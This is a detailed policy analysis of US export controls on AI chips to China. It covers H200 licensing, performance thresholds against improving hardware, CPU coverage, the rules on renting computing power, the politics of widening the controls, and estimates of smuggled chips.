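The chips reached China slowly. In February, Nvidia received its first license, for a small number of H200 chips (The Straits Times, *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*). In May, about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy chips but had not received any. In July, Kessler told Congress that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

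By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. In January it had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026), but later advised companies to hold back on purchases. Its planning agency now approves each purchase. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each in the summer and had to keep most of the rest outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong.

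On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, without giving a reason. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter ending October 25. At about $27,000 each, the price in early press reports, that would be roughly 90,000 H200s, far fewer than the estimated 600,000 chips stored in Hong Kong. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

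Nvidia announced the halt while Jensen Huang, its longtime chief executive and the main lobbyist for these sales, was out of office because of the Megaspeed scandal. He has since returned, according to HeadTopics' *Trump administration blacklists Megaspeed and tightens Nvidia chip export rules to China*, so the halt may not last.

Some chips also reached buyers that the rule excludes. Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with close ties to the army had bought H200s in October, although it was on a US export blacklist. Sen mentions in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens* that small volumes reached customers through intermediaries, which is one way such a sale could happen.

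### Half-owned companies

The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations, did widen the perimeter, and suspending it narrowed the perimeter again. As the Federal Register (2025) sets out, the stakes of several listed owners count together, with results like these:

| Who owns the buyer | Listed ownership | Restricted |
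|---|---|---|
| One listed company owns 30 percent and another owns 20 percent | 50 percent | Yes |
| A listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of the buyer | 50 percent | Yes |
| One listed company owns 49 percent | 49 percent | No, but a warning sign |

In the first row, neither owner controls the buyer, and the two may not cooperate. In the second, the listed company's economic share of the buyer is only 30 percent, but the holding company is itself restricted because of its owner, so its whole stake counts.

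The rule covers companies that BIS has never heard of, but sellers have to identify them. A seller that knows a listed organization owns part of a customer has to work out how much, and needs a license if it cannot. Chinese ownership records are often incomplete, and ownership changes. An owner can also sell 1 percent to fall below the ownership limit, just as a chipmaker can slow a chip to fall below a speed limit.

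BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would spare exporters 245 license applications. The number is small for a rule that could cover thousands of subsidiaries, probably because many sellers would have dropped those customers instead of applying for licenses they expected officials to refuse.

### Rare earths and the trade truce

The rule was in force for about six weeks. On October 9, 2025, China announced that it would expand its own controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in products from electric cars to missiles. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. The new rules would have required a Chinese license for many foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. The usual US threshold for American parts in a foreign-made product is 25 percent.

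At the end of October, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce under which both countries suspended their new controls. The Affiliates Rule was set to return automatically on November 10, 2026, and BIS published an extension of its suspension only the day before. The truce and the suspension now end on January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

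If the two governments do nothing, the rule takes effect again. This gives American negotiators a threat they can carry out without further action, but exporters have to prepare for a rule that may never apply.

China can also use export controls as leverage. It had suspended until late November 2026 a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. These minerals are used in chips and weapons. China's rare earth shipments remained far below their level before the 2025 trade war, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

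The rule may have had security value even though Washington suspended it, since American officials may have believed that a year of mineral supplies was worth more than restrictions on subsidiaries. But Beijing learned from the exchange that threatening supplies can remove an American control, and the exchange also makes the security reasons for later controls less convincing abroad. BIS still issued a new control during the truce. Its November rule on rented computing power came days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

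### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang argued for years that bans hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Programmers write AI software for the chips they have, and most of it runs on Nvidia's programming system, CUDA. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and test much of its code. Chinese companies have less reason to do this while they can buy from Nvidia, and Huawei earns less money to design its next chip. Kessler took this view in January 2026, saying controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

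Opponents reply that Chinese AI developers lack computing power most of all. Mast warned at a January hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). BIS approved chips with a combined TPP of at least 13.9 billion. Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. At a TPP of about 12,000 each, those come to roughly 7.2 billion, so BIS approved nearly twice as much computing power.

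Such sales would slow Chinese chip programs only if Huawei lost customers to Nvidia. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder told investors in May 2026 that he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips for training and received 16,000. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, H200 sales add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's orders. The state also supports Chinese chipmakers directly and reserves its own data centers for them, so they have money and buyers whatever Nvidia sells. On this evidence, opponents of the sales have the better argument for the next few years.

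The dependence argument is stronger over a longer period, once Chinese factories can meet demand and have to compete for customers. China's policy gives it some support. The government left hundreds of thousands of chips in Hong Kong while the price of an H200 server tripled, which it would have had little reason to do if it expected imports to do its chipmakers no harm. It may also have feared hidden vulnerabilities and wanted bargaining power, and Chinese officials have cited both security and dependence on American technology.

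Sen reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with the US limits. The orders total more than $35 billion, over 14 times what Nvidia earned from licensed data center chips in China in its best quarter under the new policy. Chinese companies can therefore remain dependent on Nvidia without the H200, which weakens the case for selling it.

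## What improving hardware does to a fixed limit

The January 2026 rule made officials more willing to approve chips like the H200, but since November 2023 BIS has not changed the thresholds that determine whether a chip needs a license. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule did not change them either. Over the same three years, the total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's best chip rose from 15,832 to about 140,000.

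When officials left the computer limits of the 1990s unchanged, the limits came to cover ordinary machines. The same can happen with AI chips, but data center chips have improved much faster than gaming cards, so the effect differs between the two.

### When gaming cards reach the limit

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 data center GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for both games and AI). They fitted a growth curve to each specification for the years 2007 to 2025. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years. A doubling time gives an estimate of when a line of products will reach a limit:

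Years to reach the limit = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ current TPP)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to reach the limit. In September 2020 Nvidia's best gaming card was the RTX 3090, with a TPP of about 2,277. The limit of 4,800 is 2.11 times that, or 1.08 doublings. If gaming cards had improved as fast as data center chips, they would have reached it in about a year and a half. The RTX 4090, which is over the limit, came out two years after the 3090, just after BIS published the 2022 rule, so the best gaming card has been over the limit for almost as long as the limit has existed.

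Nvidia's current gaming cards date from early 2025. The Czech-language Centrum.cz's *24GB GeForce RTX 5080 se chystá na začátek roku 2027* lists the speed of each card's general-purpose cores in trillions of 32-bit operations per second. The cards' matrix-multiplication units run four times as fast on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the listed speed by 4 and then by 16 bits gives the total processing performance (TPP), which for the RTX 5070 is 30.9 × 4 × 16, or 1,978.

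| Card | Listed speed | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 30.9 | 1,978 | 263 | 7.5 |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 43.9 | 2,810 | 378 | 7.4 |
| RTX 5080 | 56.3 | 3,603 | 378 | 9.5 |
| RTX 5090 | 104.8 | 6,707 | 744 | 9.0 |

Only the RTX 5090 has a TPP over 4,800, but all four cards have a TPP above 1,600 and a performance density above 5.92, so Nvidia would need a license to send any of them to China if it sold them for data centers. Nvidia doesn't sell the RTX 5090 in China, where the RTX 5080 is its best card, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super GPU is canned, rumor claims*.

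Nvidia has also put this technology into laptops, which went on sale in October 2026 under the name RTX Spark. Nvidia advertises up to 1 petaflop, or 1,000 trillion operations per second, on 4-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of at most 4,000. If that figure includes the gain from skipping zeros, as Nvidia's advertised figures for its gaming cards do, the TPP is 2,000.

The RTX 5070, a typical mid-range card, was the most popular card among users of the gaming platform Steam in autumn 2026, according to the Ukrainian-language UNIAN's *Nvidia припиняє масове виробництво RTX 5090*. Its successors need to be 2.43 times as fast (1.28 doublings) to reach 4,800. When they get there depends on how quickly the cards improve, and the table compares the data center pace with two derived from the specifications of Nvidia's gaming cards.

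| Pace | Doubling time | Mid-range cards reach 4,800 | Time since the 2023 rule took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center chips, 2007 to 2025 | 1.43 years | Start of 2027 | 3 years |
| Best gaming cards, RTX 3090 to RTX 5090 | 2.8 years | Autumn 2028 | 5 years |
| Mid-range gaming cards, RTX 3070 to RTX 5070 | 7.2 years | Spring 2034 | 10 years |

The data center pace is clearly too fast for gaming cards. At that pace, a card of the RTX 5080's class should have passed 4,800 in the autumn of 2025, but Nvidia was still selling the same RTX 5080 in December 2026. The RTX 5070 replaced the RTX 4070 after almost two years and was only about 6 percent faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracked 170 AI chips and cards of many kinds, also found slower growth than Del Sozzo and colleagues did, at 36 percent a year compared with 62 percent.

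*RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (TweakTown, 2026) cites leakers who say Nvidia's next generation of gaming GPUs may not arrive until 2028, although the company had released one about every two years for a decade. This is partly because memory makers earn more by supplying AI chips, and gaming memory has become so expensive that Nvidia reportedly canceled a version of the RTX 5080 with more memory. Mid-range cards are therefore unlikely to cross the limit for years. The class just below the top is closer, because a successor to the RTX 5080 needs to be only a third faster to cross it.

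### What 12 million TPP buys

The 12 million TPP limit on rented computing power is only weeks old, but it is usually described as equal to about 750 H100s, and Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022. Reaching the limit takes far fewer newer chips.

Nvidia lists its newest data center chip, Rubin, at 35 petaflops for training with 4-bit numbers. That is 35,000 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 140,000.

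| Chip | Trillions of operations per second × bits | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 989.5 × 16 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B300 | 14,000 × 4 | 56,000 | 215 |
| Rubin | 35,000 × 4 | 140,000 | 86 |

Nvidia sells Rubin chips in racks of 72. One rack totals 10.1 million TPP, so a data center that rents two full racks to Chinese companies needs a license. If chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years, a dozen of the best chips will exceed the limit by the end of 2030.

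A customer at the limit still gets 12 million TPP, and newer chips provide it more cheaply, but the customer can be worse off because of how BIS calculates TPP. BIS uses the number length that gives the highest result, and chipmakers have recently added fast 4-bit arithmetic. The B300's TPP would be 36,000 on 8-bit numbers, but its 4-bit speed raises it to 56,000. A Rubin chip provides 4 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, so 86 of them provide 344 petaflops, compared with 750 for 758 H100s. A company that trains its models with 16-bit numbers therefore gets less than half as much computing from Rubin chips as from H100s under the same limit.

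A limit on the number of chips, regardless of type, instead loosens with each new generation. When Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that most countries would face a cap of about 50,000 GPUs, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and SIA fire back at US gov's new export restrictions* pointed out that nobody knew which GPUs this meant, and that the new generation was about four times as powerful for AI as the one before. The cap BIS actually set was 790 million TPP, which would have covered 49,900 H100s but only about 5,600 Rubin chips.

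A fixed TPP limit therefore covers more businesses every year without a new rule. A data center renting 100 chips to a Shanghai company is far below the limit if they are H100s and over it if they are Rubin chips. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the danger comes from the absolute amount of computing or the amount relative to what others have.

### Office and server processors that do AI

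General-purpose processors, or CPUs, run the ordinary programs on every computer. The United States exempted most of them from its speed-based export limits in 2003, but some have since come under the limits on AI chips, apparently by accident.

CSET checked more than 900 AI products against the 2023 rule. It found that three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 chip may need a full license for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors fell into the band that requires a seller to notify BIS first. BIS had not included CPUs among the kinds of chip it meant to control, although it did name them in a separate rule on weaker chips issued at the same time. CSET concludes that BIS either did not mean to cover CPUs or expected them to take years to become fast enough.

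CPUs have crossed the limits because their makers now build in units that multiply tables of numbers. CPUs normally send this work to a separate AI chip, but moving the data causes a delay that chatbot users notice, and the code is harder to write. Alibaba's cloud business advertises Intel's Xeon CPUs as an alternative to AI chips for running trained models.

CSET calculates a CPU's speed by multiplying the operations each core completes per cycle, the number of cores and the clock rate. Intel's Xeon Platinum 8592+ has 64 cores that can each complete 2,048 operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers. With every core busy, it can run at 2.9 billion cycles per second, which gives about 380 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 3,040. Its two dies cover roughly 1,526 square millimeters, so its density is 2.0, and Intel has to notify BIS before selling it to China. But Intel guarantees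 only 1.9 billion cycles per second. At that rate the TPP is about 1,990 and the chip falls outside both bands. BIS has not explained which clock rate to use for a CPU, so the chip can fall on either side of the limit.

If BIS exempted CPUs, Chinese companies could use them to run finished models and save their scarce AI chips for training new ones. If BIS keeps CPUs under the limits, CSET expects Intel and AMD to make versions for China with the extra units switched off. Intel has done this before for other reasons, first in software and then permanently in the chip. Chinese customers may still switch to Chinese processors because they cannot know which American ones BIS will restrict next. China accounted for 27 percent of Intel's revenue in 2023.

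CSET also warned that foundries would miss a Chinese CPU designed to evade the controls, because the 2023 warning sign applied only to chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which few CPUs have. The January 2025 rule partly fixed this by requiring foundries to count transistors in processors with or without HBM.

### Better software on permitted chips

As hardware improves, more products exceed a fixed limit and become controlled, while better software makes the products still below it more useful. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that these software improvements have eroded the advantage the controls gave the United States. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 along with its training code. It matched or beat leading open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 on several standard tests. Tencent reports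 in its documentation that it trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia could then sell to China without a license.

Gupta and colleagues also tested how much they could learn from the code if Tencent had not named the chip. They ruled out candidates in three steps:

1. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, which rules out AMD.
2. It uses a 16-bit number format that Nvidia has supported in its hardware only since the 2020 generation.
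3. It lets chips in different servers read each other's memory directly over a fast network, a feature that Nvidia officially offers only on data center chips.

Only a few modern data center chips fit all three. The code cannot distinguish an H20 from an A100 or an H100, so the claim about the H20 depends on Tencent's own statement. That statement is not independent proof, because naming a legal chip helped Tencent avoid trouble, though it had no other obvious reason to understate its hardware.

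The code also contains the methods that made slower chips sufficient. Tencent divided the model into many smaller parts, only some of which process each piece of text, and used numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory. Microsoft's DeepSpeed software spread the model and its training records over many chips. The H20's large memory suited this work.

This is good evidence that a company can train a strong model on chips below the limit, but weak evidence of how much the limit holds companies back, because Gupta and colleagues do not report how many H20s Tencent used or for how long. They describe the H20 as having three quarters of the H100's performance, while its TPP is 15 percent of the H100's. Tencent may have needed several times as many chips as an American company would have. American companies can use the same methods, so better software helps Chinese companies do more without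 necessarily bringing them closer to the leaders.

Their evidence of evasion is weaker than their evidence on software. Tencent's published work mentions A100s and H100s, but Nvidia sold A100s freely in China until 2022, and a company can rent either chip abroad.

### Fixed and relative needs

Supporters of thresholds can accept all this and still defend them. A weapon design needs a set amount of computing, as the F-22 story illustrated, but a company that wants to build a leading AI model has to keep up with its rivals' spending. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that developing the most advanced systems has become almost synonymous with large computing budgets and clusters.

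Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used by large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months. Since chips take about 17 months to double in speed, the number of chips used for a leading model doubles every nine months to two years. A buyer limited to a fixed number of chips of a fixed speed therefore falls further behind each year. In 2025 the best American chip, the B300, had 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could sell to China without a license. Permission to sell the H200 cut the gap to about 3.5 times, but the Rubin chip has widened it to 8.8 times.

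By this reasoning, BIS could raise a threshold as the best chips improve and still preserve an American lead, without restricting products that have become ordinary. It could also keep the threshold fixed and let the lead grow, which is closer to the aim Sullivan announced in 2022.

A threshold that rises with the frontier works less well against particular dangers. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialized systems can be dangerous with little computing, and give military uses as an example. A program that finds flaws in hospital software is just as harmful when better programs exist elsewhere, and each improvement in training methods lets someone build it on fewer chips. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS justified the November 2026 rule by citing the risk of faster weapons development, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and changes in the military balance. Of these, only the military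 balance clearly depends on relative capability. For weapons and cyberattacks, a rising threshold would eventually allow exports of enough computing to do the harm.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that a gap created by export controls will last. They point to Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe. Their gap figures assume that no company outside American control sells comparable chips, which becomes less true as Huawei's chips improve.

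TPP overstates what gaming cards can contribute to a large cluster. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second. A Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes at 22,000 gigabytes per second, and dedicated links join 72 such chips into a system that works like a single chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. An RTX 5090 connects to other cards only through its host computer, at no more than 128 gigabytes per second in both directions combined.

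Nvidia also used its software to stop gaming cards from exchanging data directly. In June 2024 an American startup, Tiny Corp., published modified software that removed this restriction on the RTX 4090. The cards can now exchange data without going through the main processor, but the connection is no faster.

### Ways to keep a limit current

Officials can raise a limit regularly, as they did with MTOPS between 1999 and 2002. Sastry and colleagues recommend revisiting controlled technologies periodically and exempting small-scale computing. The difficulty is deciding what the limit should keep pace with. The table starts from 4,800 in November 2023 and shows what the limit would be by December 2026 under each method.

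| Method | Limit in December 2026 | Chips it would put below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 4,800 | None |
| Raise it at the pace of the best gaming cards | About 10,000 | RTX 5090, A100 |
| Raise it at the pace of data center chips | About 21,000 | Also the H100 and H200 |
| Keep it at 30 percent of Nvidia's best chip, as in 2023 | About 42,000 | Also the B200 |

BIS would also have to raise the density limits, which would otherwise still cover the data center chips. A limit of 21,000 would match the ceiling BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review, although chips below that ceiling still need a license. If the main aim is to spare gamers, raising the limit to 10,000 is enough. The higher limits would release the chips that the controls were written to withhold.

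A limit tied to the best current chip would rise without a new decision, avoiding the delays and lobbying that accompanied each increase in the 1990s. But one company's product launch would then change the law for everyone else by an unpredictable amount. Nvidia's Rubin alone would have raised such a limit to 2.5 times the level set by the B300. Officials would also have to decide when a new chip counts, since Nvidia announces its chips long before most customers can buy them.

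The government has considered a similar rule. A March 2026 draft offered quick approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required talks between governments for 200,000 or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. A rule that names a current chip is easy to understand, but it becomes outdated as newer chips come out. The GB300 uses the same processor as the B300, so 1,000 of them equal 400 Rubin chips. Officials would have to update the named chip with every generation.

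The January 2026 cap on H200 sales to China adjusts with the market. It is set at half of American purchases, so it grows while Americans buy H200s and stops growing when they move on to newer chips. Officials also discussed a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese customer, according to The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer*. BIS later approved 150,000 for Tencent, so that limit cannot have applied to every customer.

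Limits on memory should in theory need changing less often than limits on arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and speed doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half as fast as arithmetic. Recent products do not follow that trend. Memory speed rose 78 percent from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, while TPP rose 27 percent, and a Rubin chip's memory is more than six times as fast as an H100's. A memory limit would cover chips like the H20, which are good at running trained models, but it would probably need updating about as often as a limit on TPP.

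Limits on cluster size address the concern about leading models most directly, because gaming doesn't require hundreds of linked chips. The limit of 12 million TPP is one of these, and its fixed number becomes outdated as hardware improves. The largest projects in the March draft, at 200,000 GB300s, would have come to 11.2 billion TPP, more than 900 times the limit. If BIS worries about rivals training models at that scale, it could raise the limit many times over. It has a reason to keep the limit where it is if it worries about smaller and more dangerous systems, even as the limit covers more data centers. A cluster limit also requires the seller to know who uses the chips, which isn't on a data sheet.

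The test of marketing purpose holds up best as hardware improves, because it contains no number of its own. It lets Nvidia sell the RTX 5080 in China although the card's density is well inside the upper band. But the maker controls the result, and the test doesn't exempt CPUs that companies sell for data centers but use mostly for ordinary work. BIS could instead exempt chips with slow links and little memory, however their makers market them. The H800 showed that slow links alone don't make a fast data center chip harmless, but the RTX 5090's connection runs at about a fifth of the limit BIS set in 2022. Games run on a single card, so Nvidia has little reason to make the connection faster.

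## Why the perimeter keeps growing

As hardware improves, more products pass a fixed limit every year, but officials have also deliberately widened the controls through a series of rules since 2022. The three common explanations are that officials may have been closing gaps that buyers had found, adopting a broader aim than keeping particular weapons from particular countries, or responding to political pressure. These explanations overlap, but each fits some decisions much better than others.

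### Closing the gaps

Every control on AI chips left buyers another way to get computing power, and BIS usually closed it with a later rule. Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a product around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day," according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The actual delays in closing these gaps ranged from nothing to three years.

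| Way around the controls | When officials could see it | Rule that answered it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips designed just under the limit | November 2022, when Nvidia introduced the A800 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| Many small chips combined | Before anyone sold such chips | October 2023 | None |
| Purchases through foreign subsidiaries and third countries | By October 2023 | October 2023, then November 2026 | Up to 3 years |
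| Advanced chips made in China with older tools | September 2023, when Huawei's phone went on sale | December 2024 | 15 months |
| Orders at foreign foundries through other companies | October 2024 | January 2025 | 3 months |
| Rented computing power | October 2023, when BIS said it shared the concern | November 2026 | 3 years |

BIS has mostly justified expanding the controls as a way to stop buyers from getting around them. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule Regarding Advanced Computing*, a law firm's summary, explains that BIS limited performance density to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* lists the 2023 extension to more countries among the measures against circumvention. In 2026 BIS added five countries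 because of what it called "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", The Vanguard USA reports. BIS said the rule on renting was meant to keep companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

The foundry rule of January 2025 is a partial exception. BIS wrote that it was responding to public requests for additional due diligence procedures, but it issued the rule three months after TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei processor. An agency's stated reasons are useful evidence of its motives, but they can omit the event that made a rule urgent.

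If BIS had only been closing gaps, it would have had no reason to limit AI chips in October 2022, because Chinese companies were buying Nvidia's A100 legally. Someone first had to decide that they should not have the chip. Closing gaps also doesn't easily explain the three-year wait over renting, because BIS already knew about that gap.

Closing one gap can open another. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that if renting computing power becomes harder, Chinese companies may buy or smuggle hardware instead, and that if they can buy more hardware, they may rent less. The institute's advisers also discussed customers who divide their work. If a customer can split a job across ten clusters, a limit may have to be ten times lower to catch it.

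Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company could rent just under the limit of 12 million TPP at each of ten unlinked data centers and have the equivalent of about 7,570 H100s. Splitting a large training run that way would be slow, but the company could easily use the chips for many smaller jobs. Cutting the limit to a tenth, or about 76 H100s (nine ordinary AI servers), would cover many businesses that nobody thinks are dangerous. Officials can keep tightening the rules like this indefinitely unless they decide how much leakage to accept.

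### From particular weapons to a general lead

In the 1990s officials argued about which military applications justified controls. The Stanford study proposed listing the military uses that needed computers whose export could still be controlled, and the policy would have ended when the list was empty. Since 2018 the law has treated American leadership in science and technology as part of national security, and Jake Sullivan said in 2022 that the lead should be as large as possible. That goal has no end point, because a lead can always be larger.

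This change, unlike gap-closing, explains the original limit on AI chips and why BIS left it unchanged while American chips became about nine times faster. It also explains why the controls spread from chips to the machines that make them, and then to parts for Chinese companies that build such machines. A buyer who obtains those parts hasn't evaded the chip limits, but might not need American chips in ten years.

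The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never dropped its older reasons for controls. In its October 2023 rule, it cited the leadership clause but also named weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance. It wrote that China wanted AI models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. With AI chips, the leadership and military aims are difficult to separate. A company can use the same chips to design a missile, write software or recommend products, so even a control aimed only at weapons restricts a general technology.

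BIS has not always acted to keep the largest possible lead. That aim would have given it reason to refuse H200 sales and to restrict the ordinary chips used in cars and appliances, which it has mostly left alone. Congress also told officials to weigh economic effects before controlling an emerging technology, a point Cremean (2025) emphasizes in *AI Export Controls* (*Berkeley Technology Law Journal*). The article concludes that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits even when officials run them efficiently, and that any new ones should be narrow.

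Tang and Tran think the government has not decided whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or influence the conditions under which it develops. The choice affects the perimeter. A cap calls for a fixed limit, while a policy of slowing China would let the limit rise, staying some years behind American chips. Officials who want influence might approve many sales with conditions, as BIS did with the H200. The rules since 2022 combine all three approaches, and none sets a condition for ending the controls.

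### Pressure in both directions

Politics explains the decisions that loosened the controls. The table sets seven decisions against the three explanations.

| Decision | Closed a gap | Protected a lead | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher limits on computers, 1999 to 2002 | No | No | Computer makers |
| First limits on AI chips, October 2022 | No | Yes | Mainly officials themselves |
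| Revised chip limits, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Officials and members of Congress |
| AI Diffusion Rule dropped, May 2025 | No | No | Chip companies and foreign governments |
| Affiliates Rule suspended, November 2025 | No | No | China, in trade talks |
| Milder review of H200 sales, January 2026 | No | No | Nvidia |
| Limit on rented computing power, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Members of Congress |

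Only the last column accounts for the four loosenings, but this is weaker support than it seems. Companies and politicians lobby for or against nearly every rule, so there is nearly always a lobby on the winning side. The timing is more convincing evidence for the political explanation. The gap in renting had been open for years when the Megaspeed affair broke, and the rule followed within days. Morrison Foerster says it came amid worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense congressional oversight. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was even more clearly tied to events outside export policy. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set an end date exactly one year after the rule stopped applying, as the trade truce required.

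Congress usually wants wider controls, but individual members also speak for companies in their districts. One member told BIS that the October 2022 rule was too broad, passing on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS responded in part by replacing a broad category of goods with specific paragraphs in nine entries of the control list. Such objections often change a rule's details without stopping it.

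Politicians also have more to fear from a control that is too loose than from one that is too strict. Newspapers can name the chip, the buyer and the official who approved a bad sale, but few voters hear about the orders that never came because a control was too strict. Officials therefore have a steady reason to add controls, except when a president wants something from Beijing or a company has the president's attention. President Trump approved H200 sales over the objections of members of his own party.

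### Why the same gaps led to higher limits in the 1990s

Buyers in the 1990s linked small computers together, bought through resellers and upgraded machines after delivery. Officials responded by raising the limits 27-fold in six years, partly because of what they thought they could control.

American firms dominated the market in both periods, so foreign competition explains less of the difference than changes in the supply of parts. In the 1990s Intel's processors were on sale almost everywhere, and anyone could build a cluster out of office computers. Today Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and only ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines. SK Hynix had 53 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory in 2023, Samsung 38 percent and Micron 9 percent, according to CSIS. A government that can influence these few companies has some chance of enforcing a limit.

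China's position also changed. In the 1990s US officials worried mainly about its nuclear laboratories. By 2022 China was the only country close to the United States in AI. It still depends heavily on foreign chips, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its exposure to chip supply disruptions at 2.7 times that of the United States.

Computer makers in the 1990s had a strong argument that exports paid for the research the Pentagon relied on, but Nvidia's version is weaker. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research institute, argued in 2025 that Nvidia could sell every chip it could get manufactured. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure that year, up from $230 billion in 2024. When supply is that short, most chips that China cannot buy go to other customers. If the shortage ends, Nvidia's argument will become stronger.

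### Estimates of smuggled chips

Smuggling is the most direct test of whether the controls stop what they cover. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways:

1. It collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. It lowered the figure for allegations that might be false and shipments that might never have arrived. It then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter comes to light, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion. The result was about 530,000.
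2. It estimated how much Chinese dealers sell. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and it added chips that companies import without a dealer. The result was about 700,000.

Epoch AI then combined the two by simulation, giving more weight to the allegations.

Both methods depend on a guess, one about the rate of detection and the other about sales per dealer. A detection rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent. The estimates also depend heavily on individual cases. Epoch AI counted 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed, equal to about 111,000 H100s, or 39 percent of all the computing power in the allegations. Nvidia has since said it identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and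 export controls?*). Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Other estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave a quantity, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

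| Estimate | Period | Smuggled computing power in H100s | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

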